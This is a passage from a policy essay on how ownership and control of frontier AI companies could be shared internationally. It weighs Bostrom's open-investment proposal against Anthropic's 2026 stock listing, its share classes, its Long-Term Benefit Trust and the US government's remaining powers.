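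The alliance that Belfield's plan needs does not yet exist either. In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared losing some of their freedom to regulate. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten countries that signed the resulting declaration. They include Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea but no EU country, so the Netherlands, where ASML is based, did not sign.

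The declaration also commits its members to much less than a joint project would. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes an agreement to treat protecting supply chains as a shared task. It would be harder for countries to agree on who should control a frontier model.

Joint oversight may be easier to achieve than joint development. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body could apply the same safety rules to every lab while the labs continued to compete. It would need much less money than a frontier project, but it could do little unless the United States and China let its inspectors into their labs.

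## Selling shares in AI companies to the world

Governments that cannot agree to build a frontier model together could instead buy part of a company that already has one. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes this as the main way for the world to share in advanced AI. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments everywhere could buy their shares, and each company's home country would regulate it.

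Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 is a partial test of the idea, because it offered the public a share of the profits but very little control.

### How the model would work

Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company, AGI Corp:

- Investors from any country, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for each country.
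- Different classes of share could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Shares with more votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI.
- Charities that exist to benefit all of humanity would ideally own a significant portion.
- The US government could block unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.
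- Some data centres would be in other countries, which would make the company harder to seize.

In this version, the government could also help AGI Corp get far ahead, for example by restricting competitors' access to chips and letting the company buy them. That would concentrate AI development about as much as a merged national project. In the other version, several companies compete, as they do now. Bostrom does not choose between them, because he thinks the better choice depends on whether AGI is dangerous enough to need one closely coordinated project. He intends both mainly for the period before superintelligence.

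### Why Bostrom prefers company law

One reason to sell shares is that a treaty organisation could take years to set up, and nobody knows how well its rules would hold up under pressure. Courts, investors and governments already know how shares work. Private investors would pay for most of the project, and the existing AI companies would resist it less than they would resist nationalisation.

Bostrom also wants powerful people to own shares, because they would then have a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the company. Foreign ownership would let rival countries gain from an American company's success, which might make them slightly less desperate to develop advanced AI first. He does not expect China to give up its own projects.

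He concedes that ordinary regulation would be too slow if capability rose very fast. Executives and officials would have to use their own judgement, so the outcome would depend more on who held the key positions. He therefore suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials working inside the company. Neither would help shareholders, who usually vote once a year. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, about two years of progress at the old rate would take place between votes.

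### Comparison with government projects

A project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. Bostrom compares this arrangement with open investment using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own a project equally and nobody else owns any, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. For the United States that is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, so open investment would be slightly more equal.

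The calculation gives no special weight to people without savings. An American without savings would have a stake in the national project but none in AGI Corp. The calculation also equates profit with influence, although the two are different at Anthropic.

An international laboratory modelled on CERN would include more countries, but Bostrom doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world, or move as fast as a company. He thinks Intelsat is closer to his model, since its members earned a return and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment. But Intelsat's members were countries, whereas individuals and companies anywhere could invest directly in AGI Corp. Intelsat later became a private company, and the public could buy its shares from 2013 to 2020.

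Bostrom accepts that a joint project between governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign company. Other countries would also have a financial reason to prefer it, because the United States would collect most of the tax on AGI Corp's profits.

### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic and some existing shareholders first sold 980 million shares at $83 each, then another 147 million when the banks running the sale used an option to buy more. According to Anthropic (2026), the sale raised a total of $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another 313 million non-voting shares for about $26 billion.

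The offer price valued Anthropic's roughly 18 billion shares at $1.5 trillion, and the public offering covered around 6% of the company. Divided equally among everyone in the world, the shares on offer would have been worth about $11 per person.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the sale, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Holders | Share of profit | Votes |
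|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on a few matters |

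According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the trust elects the other four. The founders have enough votes to choose those three alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

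Outside investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one class of investors used to elect its own director. The founders' extra votes were new, and The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that they were meant to protect the founders from shareholder pressure. Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share.

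### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust exists to make Anthropic balance profit against its public mission. It has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors.

The main power of the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to elect and remove four directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they do not run the company or set its strategy. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain major decisions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust's governing agreement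 is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone can dissolve the trust.

The trust chooses four directors, but for one of those seats a board committee can reject its choice and let employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The seat matters because, with the founders' three, it would make a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

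The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then presumably elect three directors, but the trust would still choose the majority. This might not happen for decades, long after a rapid rise in capability.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring gave its non-profit foundation about 26% of the for-profit company and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation can therefore spend its share of OpenAI's gains on charity, whereas Anthropic's trust owns no share of the profits. But the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, which gives it a financial reason not to slow the company down. At the time, nearly the same people also sat on both boards, which made it harder for one board to check the other.

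### What 1% of Anthropic buys

At the offer price, 1% of Anthropic cost about $15 billion. Working out how many votes come with it requires the proportion of the company that is Class A. From the prospectus, Zinner gives Amazon's stake as 14.6% and Google's as 13.4%, all without votes. Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund and the other business partners that bought shares in November bring the non-voting part to about 34%, which leaves at most 66% for Class A. A buyer of 1% of the company in Class A shares therefore has

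share of the general vote = (1% ÷ 66%) × 49.9% ≈ 0.76%

| | 1% held in Class A | 1% held in Class N |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profit | 1% | 1% |
| Share of the general vote | 0.76% | None |
| The same, if the founders cannot agree | 1.5% | None |
| Say over the trust's four directors | None | None |

The third row is higher because, when most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as those of Class A. The buyer's votes would also count for less if business partners sold their shares to outsiders, because those shares would become Class A. If the partners sold all their shares, a 1% stake in the company would carry 0.5% of the general vote.

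The share of profit is also worth little so far. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, 1% of which is less than $10 million, and an operating loss in the third. Buyers are paying for profits they expect later, which they may not receive as cash. Mowshowitz heads one part of his commentary on the filing "There Will Be No Dividends". Without dividends, shareholders gain only if they can sell their shares for more than they paid.

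A much larger stake would not give its buyers control. Leicht thinks a joint frontier project would cost $500 billion. With that money, a group of countries could have bought a third of Anthropic at the offer price. They would have had about a quarter of the general vote, and the founders could still have chosen all three directors that vote elects.

### Who can afford the shares, and when

The richest 1% of people own almost half the world's wealth, so most shares would go to people who are already well off. Bostrom calls this unfortunate but argues that most poor people would have even less under the realistic alternatives, a closely held company or a national project. He adds that pension funds, governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf, and that taxes on the profits would pay for public services in several countries.

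Anthropic offers some support for the hope about charities. Its Public Benefit Fund received about 5% of the company, worth $70 billion at the offer price. The founders also plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Together the gifts would be worth nearly twice as much as the shares sold to the public. But the fund's shares carry no votes, and the founders keep 50.1% of the votes however many shares they give away. The people who benefit from the gifts would depend on others to decide who receives the money.

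Much of the rise in value came before the public could buy shares. Private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and at $965 billion in May, when it raised $65 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*). The offer price in November implied almost four times its February valuation, and new investment explains only a small part of the increase.

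Most small investors did not get the offer price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and closed at $97.17. They closed at $88.91 the next day, so anyone who had bought at the opening price had lost a fifth of their money. Selling shares earlier would give the public more of the gains during a rapid rise in capability, but also more of the losses if a lab fell behind.

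Bostrom considers, but does not rely on, the argument that none of this would matter if AGI made the world immensely rich, because even a tiny stake or a slightly generous billionaire could provide for everyone. He does not rely on it because the wealth might not arrive, its owners might not stay generous, and some people care about having more than others have. Owning shares also reassures people before AGI arrives in a way that a prediction of future generosity does not.

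### Profit without a say

Under Anthropic's voting rules, open investment loses the advantage it had in Bostrom's inequality figures. Suppose Class A shares were distributed as unequally as shares are worldwide, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91. If seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes and Class A holders share the rest, the coefficient for votes is about 0.96, the same as for a project owned equally by all Americans. This calculation leaves out the four directors whom no shareholder can vote for.

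Bostrom would ideally spread both votes and profit widely. But he suggests special share classes to persuade founders to list their companies, since many would otherwise keep them private to avoid losing control. Anthropic's listing is the kind of compromise he had in mind, and it shows how far a company can depart from his ideal and still sell shares to the public.

Giving shareholders more votes would not necessarily make Anthropic safer. Investors who wanted quick profits could press it to release a dangerous model, which is one reason to protect the board from them. A few fund managers would also hold many of the votes. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. He compares them to elected representatives, but savers who dislike how they vote can only move their money elsewhere, which may be difficult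 if an employer chooses the pension fund.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth can sue if the directors fail to do so, but customers cannot. A foreign government could easily hold that much, though a court would probably give the directors wide discretion over the balance.

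### What the host government can still do

A listing does not limit what the US government can do to a company. If foreigners had owned half of Anthropic in June 2026, they would still have lost access to Fable 5, because a share carries no right to use the product. A ban on foreign customers could also reduce the value of their shares.

Bostrom accepts that the host might restrict sales, and claims only that foreigners would be better off with shares than without them. To make seizure harder, he suggests keeping some model weights abroad and giving other countries a way to shut down American data centres. Each country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six would have to stay silent to stop the data centres. American engineers might still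 be able to remove the mechanism, as they might the switches in Forethought's design.

The political protection he describes has a drawback he does not discuss. People with savings in AI companies have a reason to oppose confiscation, but they have the same reason to oppose a safety rule or a pause that would reduce profits. As more voters and officials own shares, the companies could become harder to regulate, even when regulation is justified.

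### Where control remains

Public shareholding spreads future profits and losses more widely than private ownership does. If a country's workers lose income to AI, its pension fund could recover some of it by owning shares in several labs, without guessing which one will win. Listing also makes information about the companies available to people who own no shares. Anthropic's filings revealed how much it pays SpaceX for compute and that it had met its own threshold for accelerating research. Bostrom lists such disclosures among the reasons companies prefer to stay private.

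Decisions about which models to train, who may use them and how to divide the chips stay with the company's executives and the board that the founders and trustees choose. The US government can override some of those decisions. Suppliers also have influence through their contracts. Zinner reports that Anthropic has to pay about $71 billion under its existing commitments in the year from October 2026, and that suppliers have rights over when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent. He adds that this doesn't prove any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. But a landlord who can take back a data centre has power over the company that a shareholder with 1% does not.
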